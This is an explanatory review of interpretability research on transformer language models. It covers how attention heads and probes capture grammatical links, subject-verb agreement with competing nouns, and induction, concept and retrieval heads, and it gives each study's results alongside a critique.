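Because of the causal mask in a decoder, a head can link "the" and "chair" directly only if "chair" attends back to "the". This rules out many of the patterns found in BERT, where the child usually attended to its parent in the best heads, even when the parent came later.

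Sashida and colleagues compared three decoders, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, with BERT-large on annotated English web text. For the decoders, they counted a grammatical link as a hit when the later word attended most to the earlier one. For BERT, they counted attention in either direction, so its scores aren't directly comparable. They also scored paths of two or three links, such as the one from "sat" through "chair" to "on".

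These are the best heads' scores for the three most common two-step paths and the single links that make them up:

| Words linked | Steps | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and noun ("sat", "chair") | 1 | 0.405 | 0.311 | 0.266 | 0.313 |
| Verb and preposition ("sat", "on") | 2 | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| Noun and modifying noun ("book", "science" in "book of science") | 1 | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
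| Noun and preposition ("book", "of") | 2 | 0.764 | 0.829 | 0.788 | 0.858 |
| Preposition and its noun ("on", "chair") | 1 | 0.463 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.893 |
| Two joined words ("cats", "dogs" in "cats and dogs") | 1 | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| First joined word and conjunction ("cats", "and") | 2 | 0.456 | 0.519 | 0.485 | 0.594 |
| Conjunction and second joined word ("and", "dogs") | 1 | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.360 | 0.639 |

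In all four models, the two-step path to a preposition or conjunction scored higher than the direct link between the two content words. Sashida and colleagues conclude that models use both routes, sometimes through the same heads and sometimes through different ones.

But the words at the ends of the two-step paths are often neighbours, so heads that attend to the previous token could produce many of the hits. Sashida and colleagues therefore repeated the test without adjacent words. Their counts also make it possible to work out what share of the pairs were adjacent, which is the score a head would get by always attending to the previous word:

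| Two-step path | Adjacent pairs | GPT-2 XL, without them | Llama 3 8B, without them | Qwen3-8B, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and preposition | 48% | 0.566 | 0.488 | 0.563 |
| Noun and preposition | 85% | 0.373 | 0.415 | 0.440 |
| First joined word and conjunction | 42% | 0.374 | 0.361 | 0.319 |

A head that always attended to the previous word would score 0.85 on links between nouns and prepositions, higher than the best head in any of the three decoders. Llama's score of 0.829 is therefore no evidence that its best head follows grammar, and the score fell to 0.415 when adjacent pairs were excluded. Excluding them hardly changed the scores for links between content words, because the linked words are almost never adjacent.

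Only some of the main patterns survive this check, contrary to what Sashida and colleagues say. The path from verb to preposition still scored higher than the link from verb to noun in all three decoders. The path from noun to preposition scored higher than the link between the two nouns only in Qwen, and the path to a conjunction no longer scored higher than the link between the joined words in any model. The study also has no baseline for other fixed distances, so a tendency to attend two or three words back could account for some of the remaining hits.

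Scores for the six other paths vary widely. The path from "going" to "to" in "going to get" scored 0.92–0.95 in the decoders, but those two words are usually adjacent. For loosely connected clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", neither the single link nor the two-step path scored above 0.26 in any decoder.

Whether two words are two steps apart also depends on the annotation scheme, as Sashida and colleagues acknowledge. Stanford Dependencies link "sat" directly to "on", so the heads may just fit that scheme better in this respect. The researchers suggest that predicting the next word favours short routes through nearby prepositions and conjunctions. However, BERT-large also scored much higher on verb-preposition pairs than on verb-noun pairs, so next-word prediction can't be the whole explanation.

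### Flattening the selected heads

To see whether these heads matter, Sashida and colleagues made their attention uniform. They kept the weight on the first token, to leave attention sinks intact, and spread the rest equally over the other available tokens. If the original weights at token i are αᵢⱼ, the new ones are:

α′ᵢ₁ = αᵢ₁, and α′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ₁) / (i − 1) for every j from 2 to i

For example, weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The head still passes on information, but it no longer selects among the tokens after the first.

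They measured the effect on two tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical, and a model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage and requires the wider context. In GPT-2 XL, flattening lowered accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
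|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for verb and noun | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for verb and preposition | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads did less harm in each case. Sashida and colleagues give exact drops only for GPT-2 XL, but they report a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. On both tests, the selected heads mattered more than random ones, the heads for verbs and prepositions generally mattered more than those for verbs and nouns, and flattening both groups did the most damage. When they flattened between 5% and 25% of all heads, the selected heads usually still mattered more than random ones. The main exception was Llama on LAMBADA, where the difference was smaller.

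Heads chosen for most of the other relations gave similar results, but for loosely connected clauses, flattening the selected heads did no more harm than flattening random ones.

These results show that the selected heads are important, but not that they are important because they follow grammar. Nearly half of the verb–preposition pairs are adjacent, so the selected heads probably include previous-token heads, which models need for many other purposes. That could explain why flattening the heads for verbs and prepositions reduced performance on LAMBADA five times as much as on BLiMP, which tests grammar more directly. A better control would be to flatten heads that attend to the previous word equally often but don't follow the grammatical relation.

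### Grammar in the vectors

Researchers also look for grammatical relations in words' vectors, because a word's vector may contain information about its grammatical partner that arrived indirectly, through other words. They use a probe, a small model trained to recover this information from the vectors.

In August 2026, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, used a probe to measure how well the vectors represent each relation. The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector x to 64 numbers. Training adjusts it so that, for any two words i and j in a sentence:

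‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between the words in the tree

The study used Stanford Dependencies, in which "sat" and "chair" are two links apart in "He sat on the chair", so the squared distance between them should be about 2. The procedure then connects all the words into the tree with the smallest total length. At the best layer of each model, the method recovered 81.5% of the links in BERT-base, 77.6% in GPT-2 and 78.3% in GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. Results for two other encoders were similar.

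Relations varied widely around these averages. Links to adverbial clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", were among the hardest. The auxiliaries of passive verbs, such as "was" in "was eaten", were among the easiest. The two relations were about equally common in the test text, so frequency doesn't explain the difference. But 90% of passive auxiliaries were within two words of their verb, while 90% of adverbial clause links spanned up to 17 words.

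On average, recovery fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Clauses like "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies" were an exception in BERT, where the probe recovered them about equally well at all distances.

Relations were also harder to recover when they had more varied parents. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

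H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ Z(x, y) p(y), where the first sum runs over parents x and the second over parents y

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's parents that are the word x, and Z is the similarity of two words on a scale from 0 to 1. For a relation with two parent words, each used half the time, H is 1 bit if the words are completely dissimilar, about 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 if they are interchangeable.

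For BERT-base, the best fit across 42 relations was:

share recovered = 1.045 − 0.082H − 0.252μ + 0.163σ

Here, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of distance. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations. Doubling every distance in a relation lowers the predicted share by about 17 percentage points, and one more bit of variety among parents lowers it by 8. In GPT-J, the corresponding drops are about 13 and 7 points. Variety among children has no comparable effect.

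Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that varied parents make it harder for an attention head to find the right one from the child. That may be true of BERT, where the child usually attends to the parent. In a decoder, the child can't attend to a parent that comes later, as the parents of most subjects and determiners do. Variety among parents had a similar effect in the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J, so direct attention from child to parent probably isn't the full explanation.

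The same probe recovered only 9.3% of links from a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order, and distance no longer made a difference. The findings therefore depend on what the models learn from word order, not just on the probe or the annotated text. But the study doesn't show that the models use the information the probe recovers. It also covers only English, where word order carries much of the grammar.

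### When syntactic heads appear in training

Flattening a head after training can show whether the finished model relies on it, but not whether the model needed it to learn grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, investigated this by tracking BERT-base through training. The loss fell abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As it began to fall, the attachment score of the model's heads jumped and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply soon afterwards. The order was the same in all three training runs.

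To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the sum running over all pairs of grammatically linked words

L_BERT is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two grammatically linked words. Training discourages attention between these words when λ is positive and encourages it when λ is negative.

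When the penalty lasted throughout training, the heads did not develop their usual grammatical pattern, BLiMP scores did not suddenly improve, and the loss was worse in the long run. Rewarding the pattern helped early in training but made the final model worse, so more attention to grammatical partners isn't always better.

Unlike a lasting penalty, a penalty for only the first 3,000 steps made models better than ordinary ones after 100,000 steps, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. With a lasting penalty, the loss had an earlier sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing way of predicting words. Ending the penalty during that drop gave the worst results, and continuing it past the drop kept the grammatical heads from developing properly later.

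This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention pattern and grammatical ability changed with it. However, the penalty discourages all strong attention between linked words, many of which are neighbours. BERT may need to exchange information between those words without needing heads that specialise in particular relations. Among ordinary training runs, those with higher attachment scores didn't show better abilities. The experiment involved only BERT, so the sequence may be different in decoders.

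### Function words as cues to grammar

The most common two-step paths in the decoder study have a preposition or conjunction at one end. Function words like these may help a model learn grammar. "The" signals that a noun is coming, and "on" usually begins a phrase about place or time. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* reports that across 186 languages, function words are frequent, occur in predictable grammatical contexts and tend to appear at the edges of phrases.

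To find out which of these properties matter, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on about 76 million words of English Wikipedia, with the function words altered in various ways. They altered the BLiMP sentences in the same way and left out questions that depended on the function words themselves:

| Change to the function words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Only five different function words, one per category | 70.9% |
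| Each word replaced by ten invented ones | 69.7% |
| Words moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7% |
| Each word determined by the word after it | 67.4% |
| Words chosen at random | 67.0% |
| All function words removed | 60.7% |

Breaking the connection between each function word and its type of phrase did the most harm, apart from removing function words entirely. In the training text with random function words, a function word still appeared in every usual position but gave no information about the phrase that followed. The small drop with only five function words could be due to chance.

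The researchers also identified the heads that attended most to function words in each category of BLiMP. In the model trained on ordinary English, a few heads, mainly in the third and fourth layers, accounted for most of this attention. In most of the altered versions, the attention was spread over more heads. The evidence for this difference is mixed, because in one of the three training runs, attention in the ordinary model was less concentrated than in three of the five altered versions that still had function words.

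Removing function words only at test time did the most harm to the model trained on ordinary English and the least to the models trained on text where function words were random or determined by the next word. So how much a model relies on an earlier "the" or "on" depends partly on how informative such words were in its training text.

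## Does grammar win when a nearer noun competes?

In simple sentences, current transformers strongly prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, even when a nearer noun has the opposite number. But the nearer noun makes the wrong form more probable, and in 2025 some leading models still made many mistakes with deeply nested clauses.

After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" if it relies on the subject, "keys", and a lower one if it relies on the nearer noun, "cabinet". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. Some models might give "are" a higher probability for unrelated reasons, so researchers also test sentences such as "The key to the cabinets". The two nouns must differ in number, because after "The keys to the cabinets" the model should give "are" a higher probability whichever noun it relies on.

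### Recurrent networks

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained a small LSTM to guess whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. Its error rate on about 1.2 million new sentences depended on the last noun between the subject and the verb:

| Last noun before the verb | Singular subject | Plural subject |
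|---|---|---|
| No noun in between | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Opposite number | 6.5% | 5.4% |

When no noun came in between, errors hardly increased as the distance grew to 15 words. With four competing nouns, the error rate reached 17.6%.

A version of the network that was given only the common nouns, in their original order, was wrong 46.4% of the time when the last noun competed, so the full network must have used other words to identify the subject. Function words seem to have been especially useful. With one competing noun, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced one, and 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

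This LSTM had learned from examples labelled singular or plural. Models trained only to predict the next word did much worse. On sentences with one competing noun, a small one chose the wrong verb form 32.6% of the time, and a Google model with about a billion parameters 28.5%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction wasn't enough to learn agreement. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes a 2018 study that contradicted this, in which LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction were highly accurate in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

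### Transformers on simple sentences

Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. One set of sentences began like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", followed by "was" or "were". Their averages imply these ratios between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs:

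| Subject | Other noun has the same number | Other noun has the opposite number |
|---|---|---|
| Singular ("slogan") | 149 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Plural ("slogans") | 49 to 1 | 38 to 1 |

The correct verb is favored by a wide margin in all four cases. But after "slogan", the incorrect "were" is a much stronger competitor when the nearer noun is "posters" than when it is "poster". After "slogans", a singular noun has little effect. Plural nouns also mislead people more easily than singular ones do. These results are averages of logarithms, so a model may still prefer the wrong verb in some sentences.

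A model could do well on such tests by memorizing which verb forms usually go with particular nouns. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) tried to rule this out by teaching a pair of invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text. Each picture showed either one creature or several, and the captions were identical apart from the new noun. Training changed only the vectors of the two new tokens.

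The models then chose the right verb for these nouns more often than chance, even with three competing nouns between the noun and the verb. They did worse than with real nouns, and accuracy fell as competing nouns were added. Still, the new nouns had not appeared with singular or plural verbs in any text, so the models must have applied something more general than memorised pairs.

### Nested clauses

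"The keys that the man holds are for his car" has one subject and verb ("man holds") inside another ("keys are"). Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found that four transformers were almost perfect on inner verbs like "holds". Adding three words before the verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", lowered their accuracy below chance.

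Models can also wrongly make a verb agree with a noun farther away than its subject. In this example, "man" and "cabinet" are both singular, so the wrong form, "hold", would agree only with "keys", the farthest noun. A preference for nearby nouns can't explain that mistake.

Unlike the people in comparable experiments, though, the models had received no instructions. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a later study in which Lampinen first gave two versions of the language model Chinchilla a few example sentences. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion version did better on almost all the nested structures. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen also found that people seem to perform near chance on the first few difficult sentences, even after training. The original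 failure was therefore partly due to how the researchers ran the test.

More recent studies tend to test models with questions about nested sentences instead of comparing verb forms. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) used sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", where "barber" is nearer to "climbed" than the subject, "banker". GPT-5 answered every question about this type correctly and scored 98% on doubly nested sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People scored 36.9% on the first type and 32.3% on the second, but they saw each word for only 0.4 seconds and had five seconds to answer.

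The 98% doesn't show whether GPT-5 could link "man" to "sat", because the questions were about the innermost clause, such as whom the student liked. The words needed to answer them are close together ("the teacher that the student liked").

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models about every noun in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy. The questions also covered counting and causes, so not every mistake was about grammar.

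Meaning mattered more as the nesting deepened. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about as well on implausible sentences, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", as on plausible ones. With six, they did more than 9 percentage points better on plausible sentences. The models seem to have relied more on what usually happens when the structure became hard to follow.

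### Retrieval by cues

Psychologists use the theory of cue-based retrieval to explain why competing nouns mislead people. According to this theory, readers can keep only a few items in mind, so when they reach a verb, they have to retrieve its subject from memory. The verb provides cues, and readers are most likely to retrieve the noun that best matches them.

When readers reach "are", they use the cues "subject" and "plural" to retrieve the noun it goes with. In the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinet are", "key" matches the first cue and "cabinet" matches neither. In "The key to the cabinets are", "key" matches "subject" and "cabinets" matches "plural", so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the mistake. Experiments support this explanation, since people read "are" faster in the second sentence. Psychologists call the effect similarity-based interference.

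Attention works similarly. A query is like a set of cues, the keys are like the features of items in memory, and better matches receive more weight. Ryu and Lewis (2021) tested this comparison with GPT-2 in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*. They first measured surprisal, the loss on a single word. A competing noun that matched the wrong verb lowered GPT-2's surprisal at that verb, just as it makes people read the verb faster. The same was true of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

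In a few GPT-2 attention heads that tended to link verbs to their subjects, attention was more spread out when a similar noun was present. GPT-2 had learned the cues for linking verbs to subjects by predicting the next word.

Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, objected that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which would mean 144 retrievals at every word, while the theory of human memory allows one or two. They therefore built a recurrent network with a single attention head and trained 15 copies on Wikipedia text. Ten of the copies also learned to label each word's grammatical category, which made the head attend to subjects more often.

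Their test sentences came from an experiment in which people judged whether a verb could continue a phrase. "The drawer with the handles really" can't continue with "open", because "drawer" is singular, but "handles" matches the verb in number. "The drawer with the knife really" can't sensibly continue with "cuts", but a knife does cut things. Timkey and Linzen compared the attention that the verb gave to the subject, s, and to the other noun, n:

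R = αₛ / (αₛ + αₙ)

If the subject has a weight of 0.12 and the other noun 0.10, R is 0.55. A lower R should mean that people notice the problem less often. A competing noun lowered R when it matched the verb in number or meaning, and when it matched in both, the two effects added up, as they did in people.

In GPT-2, however, a competing noun's number interfered with one of the attention heads that Ryu and Lewis had selected, but its meaning did not. The reverse was true of another head. So no single head's attention measures how much a competing noun interferes with the whole model.

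Another problem is that these attention weights were measured at the verb, but a model predicts "is" or "are" at the token before it. Attention from "are" back to "keys" comes too late to affect that prediction, although it may help the model predict what follows. The attention results therefore don't explain the surprisal results.

### Where human and model errors differ

Without a competing noun, people rejected the bad continuations 75–90% of the time, but R was only 0.53 to 0.56. Timkey and Linzen found that the head often spread its attention over many earlier words, whereas in the theory, people retrieve one item. Number also misled the head more than meaning did, while both misled people equally. Surprisal matched people better in how number and meaning compared.

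Models differ more from people on other sentence structures. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", where the correct subject, "officer", is nearer to the verb than the competitor, "marines". People read the wrong verb "want" faster after "marines" than after "marine". Most of the models showed this effect too, but they also showed effects that people don't. Ten of the eleven gave the correct "want" a higher probability after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". The theory predicts no such benefit, and no model reproduced the whole human pattern.

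Models and people may make the same errors for different reasons. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that people's agreement mistakes appear in training text, so a model could learn to imitate them without retrieving anything the way people do.

### Shared units for agreement

Like verbs, determiners have to agree with nouns ("these keys"), and reflexive pronouns have to agree with the nouns they refer to ("the girl hurt herself"). In December 2025, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues investigated whether seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters use the same components for these types of agreement (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*).

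A unit here is one entry of the residual stream in one layer. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In GPT-2 XL, that is 768 of 76,800 units. Two random selections would share about 1% of their units, but the selections for different agreement phenomena shared many more:

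| Type of agreement | Overlap between phenomena of this type |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% |
| Reflexive pronoun and noun | 23.1% |

Different types of agreement shared 15–23% of their units on average, compared with 6–8% for agreement and other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models. In Gemma 3, English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of their units, but English and Chinese agreement shared only 2%.

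One of their control tests weakens this conclusion. They replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed a sentence's meaning but left it grammatical, then selected units in the same way. These units overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between different types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences testing the same phenomenon by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units. The drop from zeroing the selected units ranged from 0.8% in the DeepSeek model to 20.9% in Gemma. This suggests that the units influence some models' grammatical preferences, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the shared units harms several types of agreement at once.

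### Does attention handle the longer links?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also searched the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts separately. Agreement mainly involved feedforward units, while three other phenomena involved more attention units:

| Phenomenon | Example | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive binding | "Mary's brother hurt himself" | "Himself" must refer to "brother", not "Mary" |
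| Negative polarity | "No student has ever complained" | "Ever" needs an earlier word such as "no" |
| Filler-gap dependency | "I know what the boy bought" | "What" is the object of "bought", although it comes earlier |

They suggest that feedforward networks tend to handle local links and attention tends to handle long-distance ones. The split can't be complete, because even in "these keys", attention has to bring information about "these" to "keys" before a feedforward unit can detect whether the two match. The results from flattening heads in GPT-2 XL also show that BLiMP performance depends on attention.

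The method also makes the division harder to interpret. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured each unit at the last token of the sentence, usually some way after the words that have to agree. A unit that responds there may reflect an earlier mismatch without having helped to detect it. They also didn't switch off the attention and feedforward units separately to compare the effects.

The phenomena also don't divide neatly by distance. "Ever" is three words after "no" in the example above, while "are" is four words after "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". BLiMP includes agreement across a relative clause, which *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes as a conflict between local and long-distance coherence. The phenomena differ in much more than distance, since negative polarity depends partly on meaning and filler-gap dependencies depend on the structure of whole clauses.

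A fairer test would vary the distance between subject and verb within a single phenomenon, for example by comparing "The keys are" with "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall are". If attention units became more prominent as that distance grew, the result would support the suggestion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list long-distance dependencies among the topics they plan to study next.

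## How does attention find earlier tokens by meaning?

Some attention heads find earlier tokens by what they represent, regardless of their position in the text. The simplest attend to exact copies of the current token. In larger models, similar heads match words with their translations, line endings with earlier rhymes, and questions with the facts that answer them. Researchers can often predict where such a head will attend, but many heads do more than the first tests suggested.

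### Exact repetition

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, it makes "sat" more probable. It relies on a second head in a lower layer:

1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head copies in the information that the word before it was "cat".
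2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares its query with the keys of the earlier tokens. The key at "sat" now contains the information "comes after 'cat'", so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

Where the head attends depends on the word before "sat" and hardly at all on "sat" itself. Because the procedure works for any pair of tokens, Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with random tokens repeated in the same order, which rules out memorised phrases as an explanation.

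A model with only one attention layer can't normally do this, because the first step has to finish before the second begins. To check that this was the obstacle, the researchers let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, in proportions that training could adjust:

k′ⱼ = c kⱼ + (1 − c) kⱼ₋₁, where c is between 0 and 1

The blended key performs the same function as the previous-token head. Adding it gave one-layer models the large improvement from longer context that they otherwise lacked.

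In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads appear suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th grows from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Some predictions get worse, however. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears before "Mrs Potter", and the loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rises because the model now predicts "Dursley" again.

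Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads provide most of the benefit that large models get from context. In small models without feedforward networks, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For large models they had only correlational evidence, and other mechanisms could have formed at the same time as the induction heads.

### Translations and whole words

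Some induction heads also match text that is similar rather than identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that worked across English, French and German versions of the same sentence. It attended to the word whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25% if it had attended equally to all four combinations.

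The same two-step procedure could produce these matches if lower layers had already given similar vectors to words with similar meanings. But the procedure copies one token at a time, and a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models have a second set of heads that copy whole words.

They looked for these heads with words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output at the point where a repeated "waxwing" was about to begin, and inserted it into a run of the model on text where the word had not yet appeared. They then supplied "w" and measured the probability of "ax". A head that raised this probability was probably carrying the whole word, since its output came from before "w" appeared. To find heads that copy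 single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". The causal mask makes the last token the natural choice for concept heads, because it is the only one of the three whose vector can contain information about all of them. One of the strongest token heads in Llama 2 7B also attended to the ends of words, so the division isn't complete.

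Feucht and colleagues then disabled each set of heads in Llama 2 7B by replacing their outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, the model did worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. Without the token heads, it failed to copy random tokens but could still translate. It could still copy English words when either set was disabled, presumably because the other set is enough. Two other models gave similar results, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

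With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved other phrases around. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line instead of copying it exactly.

Concept heads seem to carry meaning separately from language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them when the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often answered with the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of "function vector" heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning. According to a study that Feucht and colleagues cite, most of a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples comes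 from function vector heads rather than token induction heads.

### Four attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Tests built around one task can miss what a head does in ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are components of the residual stream with recognisable meanings. If the stream at the current token i is roughly a sum of features f, and the stream at an earlier token j is roughly a sum of features g, then:

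sᵢⱼ ≈ Σ (fW_Q · gW_K) / √d, with the sum running over every pair of f and g

A large term identifies a pair of meanings that the head matches.

One attention head matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In its strongest pair, the query is an "ea" sound at the end of a line and the key is a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then makes another line break more probable, so it uses the rhyme to predict the end of the line, not to choose the rhyming word. It works like an ordinary induction head, but compares sounds instead of tokens. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another.

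One attention head has three jobs. Earlier research had found that it measures the width of lines, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", because the model splits both into two tokens. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. This description of the job with years was incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

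The answer-selection head was known for attending to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It did something similar when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, finding content already marked as relevant and copying it. They aren't fully convinced, and "relevant content" is vague enough to describe most useful attention.

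**The odd-one-out head.** At "Madrid", this head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test the pattern, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities "are all cities in" a country, although one was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, at the country's name, the head attended most to the foreign city. If attention didn't depend on geography, this would happen about 20% of the time.

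The researchers traced the pattern to the query and key vectors, after subtracting the average over countries or cities. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities in other countries. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

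Suppose a cosine of 1 gave an attention score of 10. The four domestic cities would then score −4.7 each and the foreign city 0.1, and softmax would give the foreign city 97% of the attention among the five. The head can therefore pick out the foreign city by giving the other four low scores, even without a positive match with the foreign city.

The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and others linked places in the same region. The test sentences probably isolate only part of what the head does.

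### Attention to a word that stores another word's meaning

One of the odd-one-out head's strangest examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave a weight of 0.87 to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about the word "a" explains this.

The text had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit organisation. At "a", an earlier head attended to that name and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream, so the odd-one-out head then paired Ivory Coast with the Zambian features at "a", just as it pairs a country with a foreign city.

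Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A mismatch therefore matters, but it can't fully explain the original 0.87, because the weight was far lower with most other mismatched countries. Disabling the earlier head would have tested the stored meaning more directly.

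Indirect routes like this one make attention weights hard to interpret. Someone who sorted this head's attention by word type would count it as attention to an article.

### Retrieval heads

In long texts, models rely heavily on a small share of attention heads to find a particular fact. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads by hiding a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted how often the token a head attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model wrote next. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token sentence had a retrieval score of 0.9.

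Only about 3–6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. A fine-tuned model largely kept the retrieval heads of its base model. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every tested model below 50 out of 100 on finding the hidden sentence. Disabling random heads did much less harm.

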